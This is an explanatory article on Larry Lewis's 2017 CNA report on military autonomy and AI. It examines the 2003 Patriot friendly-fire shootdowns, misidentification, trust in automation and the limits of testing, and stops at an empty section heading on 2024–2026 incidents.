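# Larry Lewis's 2017 CNA report on autonomy and artificial intelligence in military operations

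## What is the report, and why was it written?

*Insights for the Third Offset* is an 84-page report, dated September 2017, on how the US military should prepare for weapons and other systems that act with little or no human direction. Larry Lewis wrote it for CNA, a non-profit research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, where he directed the new Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence. Before that, he spent years working out why US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had mistakenly attacked civilians and their own side.

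According to CNA, Lewis argues that many of the difficulties are familiar even though much of the technology is new, so lessons from past operations can help the Pentagon with future ones. He believes the United States can use autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) effectively in military operations while keeping to its long-standing principles on the use of force. He calls for four near-term efforts: quick adoption of commercial technology, systems that work together, political and military freedom to use those systems, and safeguards against hitting the wrong people.

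CNA works for the Navy, the Defense Department and other sponsors. The Navy pays for the Center for Naval Analyses, CNA's defence research arm, through a standing budget line. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists a fiscal year 2018 request of $50.4 million for that line. Lewis was advising an institution that funds his employer, and he asked how to field autonomous and AI systems well.

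The report's subtitle is "Addressing Challenges of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations", but Lewis cites it with the subtitle "Opportunities and Challenges for Autonomy and AI" in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018), published the following March. The document number, DRM-2017-U-016281-Final, is the same. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), published that August, uses the original subtitle again. The slip probably comes from the title of CNA's October 2017 companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy: Opportunities and Challenges*.

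### Terms

An *automated* system carries out fixed, pre-set rules without a person performing each step. The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, worked this way in 2003 when it sorted the objects on its radar by set criteria and marked some of them as targets. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. An example would be a drone that patrolled a stretch of desert and struck any tank it recognised, without anyone approving the strike. AI is broader than either. Lewis defines it in his August 2018 paper as the ability of a computer or robot to do tasks that people associate with intelligent beings, and he treats autonomy as one of the things developers hope to get from it.

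*Fratricide*, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. For example, on 28 March 2003, near Basra in southern Iraq, two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British armoured column, killing one soldier and wounding four. Lewis uses the wider term *inadvertent engagement* for any unintended attack on friendly forces or civilians. In February 2010, for example, US snipers in Afghanistan shot dead a farmer who had climbed out of a ditch carrying something that looked like a weapon. This was a *misidentification*, because the snipers hit the man they were aiming at but were wrong about who he was. In collateral damage, by contrast, the target is valid and the victims happen to be near it.

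*Interoperability* is the ability of different systems and forces to exchange information and use it correctly. It failed at Basra, where the A-10 pilots saw orange on the vehicles and wondered whether it was a recognition panel. They asked their controller if any friendly forces were nearby, and the controller told them that friendly forces were well clear. The pilots then decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. The British unit knew its own location, but that information never reached the pilots.

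Militaries have equipment meant to prevent such errors in the air. *Identification friend or foe* (IFF) sends a coded query to an aircraft and treats a correct reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because friendly equipment can break. A Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet in March 2003, and US Central Command attributed the loss partly to the failure of the jet's IFF transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

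### The Third Offset

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Third Offset, the strategy in the report's title, in November 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017), he warned that year that the United States could no longer take its military dominance for granted at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace. His deputy, Robert Work, did the most to turn the idea into a programme. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Pentagon, after more than a decade of fighting small wars, noticed that China and Russia had built long-range air defences and missiles, which made it much harder for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe.

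An "offset" here means a technological answer to an opponent's advantage. In the early 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger conventional armies. From the mid-1970s it used precision-guided weapons and stealth for the same purpose. Work and his allies cited this history to win support for their programme inside the department. But Gentile and colleagues point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody knows whether the first two offsets would have worked.

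In an interview with NDU Press (2017), Work said that China and Russia could now assemble "battle networks" (sensors, command posts and weapons linked together) like the American ones. He expected a "step function increase in effectiveness" from putting AI and autonomous systems into the US network, as the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended. But Gentile and colleagues found that some of the strategy's leaders, and at times Work himself, did not mind which technologies came out of it so long as someone tied them to a way of fighting. Funding still went to AI, and FORCE's *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, an extract from a chapter by Work, puts the main emphasis on extra research spending on AI and on near-term projects such as Project Maven, which used computer vision to analyse video feeds.

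The Defense Department had been the main developer of the advanced technologies behind the Cold War offsets. By 2014, most relevant innovation was coming from commercial firms, many of them in Silicon Valley and not eager to sell to the military. Much of Lewis's argument rests on this change. He expects commercial research to far exceed the Pentagon's own, and other states and armed groups can exploit it just as well. To keep an advantage when everyone can buy the same technology, a country has to spot useful developments sooner and get them into working equipment faster than its rivals.

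An article from NDU Press (2018) took a more pessimistic view of the same facts, questioning whether AI and autonomy would offset anything, because the United States might not be able to keep a lasting lead in them. The strategy also lost its patron when Work left the Pentagon in mid-2017, shortly before Lewis's report came out, though Gentile and colleagues find many of his ideas in the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

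### Lewis's method

Lewis studied accidents before he turned to AI. According to CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, he spent a decade as project lead and main author of many of the Defense Department's joint "lessons learned" studies. He and Sarah Sewall wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010, which supported the generals then running the war in Afghanistan. He also wrote about combat identification in Iraq (2005), command and control there (2008), and drone strikes (2013 and 2014).

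These studies trace who knew what, and when, in single incidents. One example is the strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010, which Lewis examined in his 2014 work on counterterrorism and retells in *Redefining Human Control*. A Predator drone followed two vehicles for about three and a half hours while a US Special Forces team on the ground expected an attack. Imagery analysts watched the video from a separate site. They had no direct line to the team, so their observations went through the drone's crew, who passed on a more threatening picture than the analysts had given. The analysts had reported children, but the ground force never heard this. By the time helicopters fired on the vehicles, a third had joined them and they had moved some 12 kilometres away from the Americans. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. The people deciding whether to strike had worse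 information than others in the same operation, and a more careful pilot could have fixed only part of that problem.

Lewis then looks for recurring causes. In Afghanistan, he reports, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, though many people assume that civilians die in war mainly because they are too close to a real target. For the major combat phase in Iraq in 2003, he attributes 17 percent of US casualties (19 of 109) to fratricide. More than half of those 19 come from one incident at Nasiriyah, where Lewis counts at least ten Marines killed by American aircraft.

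Incident rates can also contradict what people believe about a weapon. Lewis's 2013 study compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents, despite their good cameras and small warheads. He blamed a complicated chain of command, poor exchange of information, and a reputation for precision that had made the forces using drones careless about procedure. He limits the finding to that period and setting, but it explains much of his approach to autonomous weapons, because drones had seemed safer than crewed aircraft and did worse in use.

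The last step is to recommend changes and see whether they help. CNA (2014) set out the same sequence, from shortfalls to root causes to concrete remedies, in a paper on counterterrorism strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. The best evidence that the approach works comes from Afghanistan after May 2009, when an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force, had his staff weigh the risk to civilians when planning operations. Units placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs, and used surveillance to learn what normal daily life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops. The force made several changes at once, so it is unclear from the decline which of them mattered. Lewis also relies here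 largely on studies he wrote or co-wrote.

In the 2017 report, Lewis applies this method to systems that the military had mostly not yet fielded. He later cites the report for its historical finding that US forces reduced fratricide fairly early through better identification technology, training and procedures, while harm to civilians was harder to reduce. Friendly units can carry equipment that identifies them, which civilians lack. In January 2017, Paul Scharre had already presented the Patriot as experience to draw on for the Third Offset, in his preface to *Patriot Wars*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

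### The problems it addresses

*Insights for the Third Offset*, CNA's two-page summary of the report, lists slow buying first. The Pentagon's standard system for acquiring equipment is designed to move carefully, while commercial AI was changing within months. The advantage Lewis hopes for depends on speed, so slow buying could lose it before any weapon reached a unit. A year later, in *Recommendations for the US Government's 2018 AI R&D Strategy Update*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the government should give up its habit of moving first and learn to follow industry quickly.

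Buying new systems faster does not help much if they cannot exchange data with the old ones. US forces had struggled for years to connect their advanced equipment, and Lewis links those failures to lost effectiveness and a higher risk of fratricide and civilian casualties. He expects autonomous systems to make this problem worse. At Basra, a pilot had a doubt and radioed to ask about it, but a machine lacking the same information will request it only if its designers have foreseen the need.

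Lewis also addresses the dispute over whether a machine should use lethal force at all, which he treats partly as a question of trust. American commanders and operators won't use a weapon unless they believe it is reliable. Allies were already voicing concern, which could complicate any coalition war. Campaigners and some prominent scientists wanted to ban such weapons before they existed, citing civilian casualties, the difficulty of making a machine comply with the laws of war, and other ethical objections.

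### US policy and the UN talks in 2017

The United States had a policy on these weapons but did not ban them. The Defense Department first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and amended it in May 2017. According to the U.S. government's working paper for the UN talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), one purpose of the directive is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The quoted phrase is close to Lewis's term. The working group behind the directive had also looked at lessons from past use of autonomy.

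Governments were discussing the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Lewis served on the US delegation. By early 2018 the talks had run for four years, and a group of government experts had met in November 2017, two months after the date on his report. Some states thought existing law was enough, and others wanted further steps to ensure oversight and safety. CNA reported in 2017 that about a dozen states were calling for a pre-emptive ban, while Lewis gave the number as about two dozen in a March 2018 paper.

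Most participants agreed that people should keep some kind of control over such weapons, but disagreed about what that meant. Several spoke of "meaningful" or "effective" human control. Some of them thought this required a person to pull the trigger, or at least to activate the weapon for each attack. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that does not specify when in an operation a person must exercise that judgment.

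## What happened in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. Lewis briefed the official panel that reviewed Patriot's performance. In his March 2018 CNA paper, *Redefining Human Control*, he uses the loss of the Navy jet to show how many chances people had to prevent the error before anyone fired.

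### How a Patriot battery worked

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van. In 2003 two people in the van ran the engagements, and a battalion headquarters coordinated several batteries.

The radar follows an object and builds a "track", a running record of its position and movement. The computer compares the track with stored criteria and classifies the object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The battery also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. In Iraq, the two relevant replies were an encrypted one called Mode 4 and a simpler code called Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used. The lack of a reply counted towards classifying an object as a hostile missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado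 GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The operators see the classification as a symbol on a screen.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode, but automatic mode gives them few other chances to step in, according to John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

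Hawley explains in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* that engineers took the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came in too fast for people to handle each step, and the Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode.

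In 2003, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence (Defense Science Board, 2005).

### The British Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, Kuwait time. Sources give both 22 and 23 March because it was still 22 March in Britain. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working, but the British inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.

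As the pilot began his descent, the Tornado's flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. An IFF query brought no reply. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had little idea what else was in the air. They fired, and both men aboard the Tornado died instantly.

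The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, while Hawley gives his in passing. The difference matters because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system.

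The inquiry also criticised the criteria for being very broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they could have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's training also focused on generic threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms.

US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*. It found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed, but considered the rules one of the causes because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft once the system had misclassified it.

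### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, which quotes Central Command. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. Ding dates the Najaf incident a day later and says the missile destroyed the battery, but Central Command's statement at the time is the better source on both points.

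### The Navy F/A-18C

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could fire only after someone returned the launchers to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18Cs were flying south after bombing Baghdad and trying to avoid Iraqi missile sites. Patriot units had moved up to the Karbala Gap in central Iraq to protect advancing US troops, who faced explicit threats of chemical attack. In Lewis's account, an E-3C radar surveillance aircraft tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them, but as unknowns, and did not link its tracks to the E-3C's. It then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

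The operator had not been monitoring the information that identified the jets as friendly. He ordered the firing units into operate mode without examining the track, and the system fired by itself a few seconds later. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley appears to describe the same order in different words. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Because of the precaution commanders had added after the Tornado shootdown, his order caused the first available launcher to fire.

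Central Command's investigators gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each site's report made the others more confident that the jet was a missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

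Accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Lewis and Central Command describe a real aircraft that the system and its operators mistook for a missile, as did Hawley in 2007. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that the missile track was false and caused by electromagnetic interference. On this account, no real object matched the track, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet while searching for a missile. Ding adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks". If that is what happened near Karbala, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed to the people relying on it, because their radars may have produced the error together.

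An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The missed chances

In the CNA paper, Lewis lists points before the launch order at which people could have made a bad decision less likely. He argues that most discussion of such cases looks instead at the launch or the order that led to it.

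The decision to put Patriot units in the Karbala Gap at all is the least convincing example of a missed chance, since the units were there to protect troops from chemical attack and moving them would have had its own risks. Lewis says the decision affected the danger but does not argue that it was wrong.

Planners also decided not to set up return corridors, which are agreed routes for aircraft coming home. A Patriot crew that sees an object in a corridor has reason to doubt that it is hostile. The Defense Science Board later recommended such corridors. The British inquiry found a related fault in Kuwait, where the people who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. If they had, the Tornado might have taken a different route.

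Lewis also faults the E-3 crew for not working towards a common air picture over the existing data links, and the Patriot operators for not trying to match outside information to their own radar data. But the Defense Science Board found that the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". If the board was right, there was a limit to how much more attentive operators could have helped.

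Lewis attributes the operators' inattention to their training and doctrine, which did not emphasise tracking everything in the air. An Army briefing from the summer of 2003 supports this explanation. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. The briefing also called for a way for air-defence controllers to communicate directly with aircraft.

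The last item is the failure to communicate engagement decisions to higher command, where people might have had a better view of the situation. Consulting them would have taken time. After White's death the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

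### How common were such incidents?

Lewis attributes 19 of 109 US casualties in the 2003 combat phase to fratricide but does not define "casualties". The military term normally includes the wounded, but he probably means deaths, because 109 would be a very low total for killed and wounded together in an invasion of that size. If so, Patriot accounts for only one of the 19, since the Tornado's crew were British. More than half of the 19 died at Nasiriyah, where A-10 pilots chose and attacked their targets themselves. The Patriot cases are therefore much more useful for understanding how automated weapons fail than for explaining most friendly-fire deaths in Iraq.

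Patriot's error rate is very different when measured per engagement than when measured per coalition sortie. US units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. (Ding gives 25 percent, but he counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire.) Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

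Both figures are correct. There were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, so even very rare misidentifications of aircraft could make up a large share of all firings. The Defense Science Board thought that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to these conditions. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* argued that because almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British, crews who could not tell an aircraft from a missile needed much stricter rules on when to fire.

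### Three explanations

Lewis blames the wider targeting process, meaning all the planning and exchange of information before a shot. He bases this on reconstructions of single incidents, and the British inquiry fits his view well. It lists eight contributory factors, from the classification criteria to the orders given to aircrew. The Defense Science Board's findings also fit, but they are not fully independent support, because Lewis briefed its task force at three meetings. He does not rank the causes, which weakens his account. For the Tornado, at least, the lack of a Mode 4 reply stands out, because the inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the engagement.

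Hawley puts more weight on the crews' training and their unwarranted trust in automation. In 2004 the general in charge of Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out what had led to the shootdowns. Hawley and his colleagues read the classified inquiries, interviewed people and watched crews train. They learned that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying objects, but the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Training consisted largely of set drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's inquiry said the system was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

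Hawley does not blame the crews, who did what the Army had taught them. He also doubts that better training alone would be enough, since people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds. He had warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his explanation is not just hindsight. Still, his case against automatic mode is clearer for the F/A-18C than for the Tornado. By the British account, a Patriot crew considered the matter for up to a minute before launching the missile that shot down the Tornado.

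Ding goes back further, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in that order. Soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding traces the Patriot's problems to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise its software. He cites congressional auditors, who found that in earlier rounds of development the Army had gone ahead with production even though tests had revealed major problems. He also notes that, before the war, testers had identified the risk that the system would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles.

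That last point is strong evidence that the Tornado shootdown was not just bad luck. But Ding overreaches when he treats IFF as a failure of Raytheon's technology in all three incidents. The British inquiry found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked and that the fault was in the Tornado. Ding also doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, given how little time and information they had. Near Karbala, however, the E-3C had already reported the jets as friendly, and Lewis says this information was available to the operator. Ding's accident cases all involve software built the old way, so they can't show how often such software works safely. His one contrasting case is a tool for scheduling flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which is very different from a missile battery.

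The three accounts are mostly compatible. The software's designers set the broad criteria, crews learned in training to trust them, and the missing corridors and poor communications left crews with little information to check a wrong classification against. Hawley himself traces the crews' errors to decisions that designers and testers had made years earlier, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley for his evidence. The accounts differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done with the same machine.

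The Army revised Patriot's software to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq, and tested the new version in 2006. Hawley's team again saw fratricides, along with dropped tracks and lost network connections like those of 2003. But the test crews had also been poorly trained, so the results could not separate the effects of the software from those of the crews.

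## What failures does the report expect, and have they occurred?

Lewis expects a failure to return if its cause recurred in past US operations and some feature of autonomous systems would preserve or worsen that cause. The clearest example in the 2017 report is interoperability, which could be even harder for autonomous systems than for existing ones, according to CNA's abstract. Lewis explained the reasons more fully in 2018, mainly in his August paper, *AI and Autonomy in War*.

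| Cause in past operations | What autonomy changes | Expected failure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems did not share information | The weapon may be out of contact, with no operator to notice an error | It attacks because of a wrong track that nobody corrects | 2017 for the general risk, August 2018 for the loss of contact |
| Soldiers and pilots mistook civilians or friendly forces for the enemy | A machine makes the identification, or influences the person who makes it | It attacks the wrong people or aircraft | 2017 for the risk, March 2018 for most of the evidence |
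| Units trusted equipment too little or too much | Systems that learn are harder to get to know | Units leave a good system unused, or rely on a bad one | 2017 for too little trust, August 2018 for both |
| Units used new equipment in ways its designers had not intended | Performance may depend heavily on the setting | The system makes errors in settings nobody planned for | August 2018 |
| Test procedures assumed fixed, predictable rules | An AI system may be unpredictable, or change after testing | It passes its tests and then behaves differently | 2017 for the need for new tests, both 2018 papers for the reasons |

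Unlike the other expectations, the one about testing is based on how the technology works, and Lewis cites no accident for it in the 2018 papers.

### When two systems disagree

Communication often breaks down in military operations, usually without causing harm. In the August 2018 paper, Lewis explains that people usually sort out their differences over time if they keep talking. But an autonomous weapon on a covert mission, or in an area where the enemy is jamming signals, may have only brief chances to communicate.

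Disagreements about radar tracks are a good example. According to a CNA article about its data-link researcher Paul Symborski, every system is supposed to send messages to the same standard, but each processes them differently. Two systems may then show different identities, speeds or positions for the same aircraft, or one aircraft may appear as two tracks. CNA encountered this problem in 1984, when a team tested Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air-defence system, and found it excellent at tracking aircraft but much worse at passing the tracks on.

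Suppose a radar aircraft and a missile battery are both tracking the same jet, which the radar aircraft has identified as friendly. The battery's equipment places the jet a few kilometres from where the radar aircraft reports it, so the computer treats the two reports as separate aircraft, and the screen shows a friendly aircraft with an unknown one nearby. The operator sees the two tracks turning together, calls the radar aircraft to ask how many jets are there, learns that there is only one, and merges the tracks.

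If an autonomous weapon were in the battery's place and had been out of contact since before the jet last turned, its stored data would show a friendly aircraft where there no longer was one, while its sensor would detect an unknown object somewhere else. Nobody could tell it that the two were the same aircraft. If its designers had foreseen this kind of conflict, they could have programmed the weapon to hold fire. But Lewis also warns of situations where all the data agree and are still wrong, so no conflict would trigger a safeguard. He suggests comparing data from several systems, which a weapon out of contact can't do during the mission.

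Lewis slightly overestimates people's ability to correct errors. Near Karbala in 2003, a radar aircraft had reported the Navy jet as friendly and people were operating the Patriot, yet nobody resolved the disagreement before the missile launched. People correct such errors when they have time, and a crew that thinks a ballistic missile is coming has very little. Autonomy would therefore do the most harm in slower operations, where a conversation could have prevented the mistake.

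Machines may also fail to work together even when they stay in contact. CNAS (2025) describes a fictional scenario with several loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. The munitions could share their target classifications and still fail to coordinate their actions.

### Misidentification

Lewis's main evidence here is the record in Afghanistan, where misidentification accounted for about half of US-caused civilian casualties. The March 2018 CNA paper describes several cases. In one, on 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. The soldiers had come under attack daily for a week and expected another attack. They took the people for men because nobody was wearing a headscarf, and one person seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence.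 The people were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17.

A machine would not have been afraid, but it would still have had to identify the same sickles. In August 2018 Lewis wrote that a machine might easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but struggle to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a local man holding a gun for self-defence.

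Lewis was also concerned about what the US military called signature strikes. In Pakistan, US drones attacked unidentified people whose behaviour suggested they were militants. Some of the dead were noncombatants, including several hostages. He thought machine learning could make such decisions even harder to examine, because the software would draw on more data and people often can't see how it reaches a result.

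The Afghan figure is limited evidence for any of this. The March 2018 paper counts casualties, but Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, quotes experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of them. These measures differ because a single incident may kill one person or dozens. The figure also comes from a war against fighters who wore no uniform, whereas in the 2003 invasion of Iraq most enemy troops were easier to recognise and were usually away from civilian areas.

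More importantly, these were human errors. They show that misidentification is a large problem, but not that autonomous weapons would make more errors than soldiers do. Lewis accepts this, and lists fewer misidentified civilians among the possible benefits of AI.

### Trust

US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan did not always use the equipment they received. They eagerly adopted some urgently supplied systems, such as those for countering roadside bombs. But according to Lewis's August 2018 paper, they sometimes preferred familiar weapons and surveillance aircraft to more capable ones, or did without. He expects commanders to be just as reluctant to use an autonomous system whose effects they don't fully understand. People forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's, so he thinks such a system may have to outperform humans before anyone accepts it.

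The opposite danger is too much trust. Lewis reports that some radar operators in the 2003 invasion overestimated the quality of their information. His main example is the loss of the Navy F/A-18C. In the August paper, he writes that the Patriot recommended the jet as a target and the operator approved the engagement. But in his own March version and in Hawley's, the system fired by itself after an order to the batteries. If that version is right, the case is weaker evidence that people approve whatever a machine recommends.

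The USS Vincennes incident is a better example. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis system labelled an Iranian airliner as a fighter in 1988. The crew had data that contradicted the label but shot the plane down anyway, killing 290 people.

Lewis's strongest numerical evidence is his comparison of drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. The drones had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents, which he blamed partly on overconfidence in their precision. Just Security reports that the comparison covers 2010–2011 and that the underlying study is classified, with only its executive summary public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether drones and crewed aircraft flew comparable missions. If commanders sent drones on more of the strikes where civilians were hard to identify, the missions would explain part of the difference. People flew the drones and decided when to fire, so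 the study provides evidence about trusting a new weapon too much, but little about autonomy.

### Unfamiliar settings and tests

Lewis also found that US units in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes used new systems for unintended purposes. At best this wasted good equipment, and at worst it raised the risk of attacking the wrong people. He names no system or incident, so the seriousness of the problem is hard to judge. The use of Patriot's automatic mode in 2003, when many friendly aircraft were flying, is a clearer case.

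AI could make this worse because a system may be very good at one task and useless at a slightly different one. Lewis gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It beat human champions, but it would have had to relearn the game from scratch if the rules or board size had changed.

The March 2018 paper gives a civilian example of the limits of testing. In November 2017, on a self-driving bus's first day on the road, a taxi stopped in front of it. The bus stopped too, but the taxi then reversed into it. The bus had followed the rules, so a test of whether it obeyed them would not have revealed the problem. Its designers had not prepared it for a driver who behaved badly, as an enemy in war would do deliberately.

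The August 2018 paper adds that some AI systems keep changing as they operate, so the system in the field may no longer be the one that testers approved.

### Is it reasonable to predict from accidents?

Lewis mostly studied engagements that went wrong. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many went right. Misidentification could cause half of all civilian casualties whether soldiers misidentified one target in 50 or one in 5,000.

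In Lewis's defence, he is mainly looking for causes that the military can remove, and accident investigators can find a cracked part in an aircraft without counting safe landings. He also looks beyond the errors that preceded each accident, saying that communication breakdowns are common and usually harmless because people correct them.

But this defence does not cover the claim that autonomy will make a problem worse. That claim depends on a comparison between two rates, and in 2018 there was almost no data on autonomous weapons. Lewis noted that no weapon had yet met the conditions for a senior review under Directive 3000.09. The March 2018 paper rightly asks governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target.

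Another objection is that the Patriot is a poor model for modern AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Patriot and Aegis among existing weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger each time. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also uses the Tornado shootdown to explain the errors to expect from AI. The March 2018 paper more carefully describes the Patriot's functions as automated, not autonomous.

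Whether engineers wrote the rules or the system learned from examples matters more than the labels. After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could identify the faulty criteria, and engineers could narrow them. A trained system may have no such rule to find. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them. Nobody could have predicted this failure from the Patriot's history.

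Still, most of the causes Lewis identifies are outside the software. A Patriot with a learned classifier would have had the same poor communications and badly trained crew in 2003. His method works well for problems like these and much less well for failures inside a trained system. He seems to have later adopted a similar distinction. In *AI Safety*, a paper for the Navy, Lewis (2019) treats technical risks as a separate type and says the Navy will need help from industry and academia to address them.

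The August 2018 paper is most outdated on general AI. Lewis defines narrow AI as machines that perform specific tasks, and general AI as a system that can perform a range of cognitive functions and respond to many kinds of input. He considered general AI a distant goal, if achievable at all, and cited one researcher's estimate of 50 to 250 years. By his definition, the large language models of 2026 are much closer to general AI than to a narrow system like AlphaGo. According to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits*, US forces have already used them to identify and prioritise targets, in the 2026 war with Iran.

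None of the five expected failures depends on general AI being far away, and general-purpose models may make some of them more likely. If people can use a model for almost anything, it is hard to define its intended setting or to know which tests would be enough. Lewis's mistaken assumption that general AI was far away does more to weaken two of his reassurances, which now need a better basis. He argued that autonomous weapons would leave no gap in accountability because only general AI could make broad decisions of its own on the battlefield. He also set aside the fear of machines acting against human interests because it depended on general AI.

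### Incidents from 2024 to 2026

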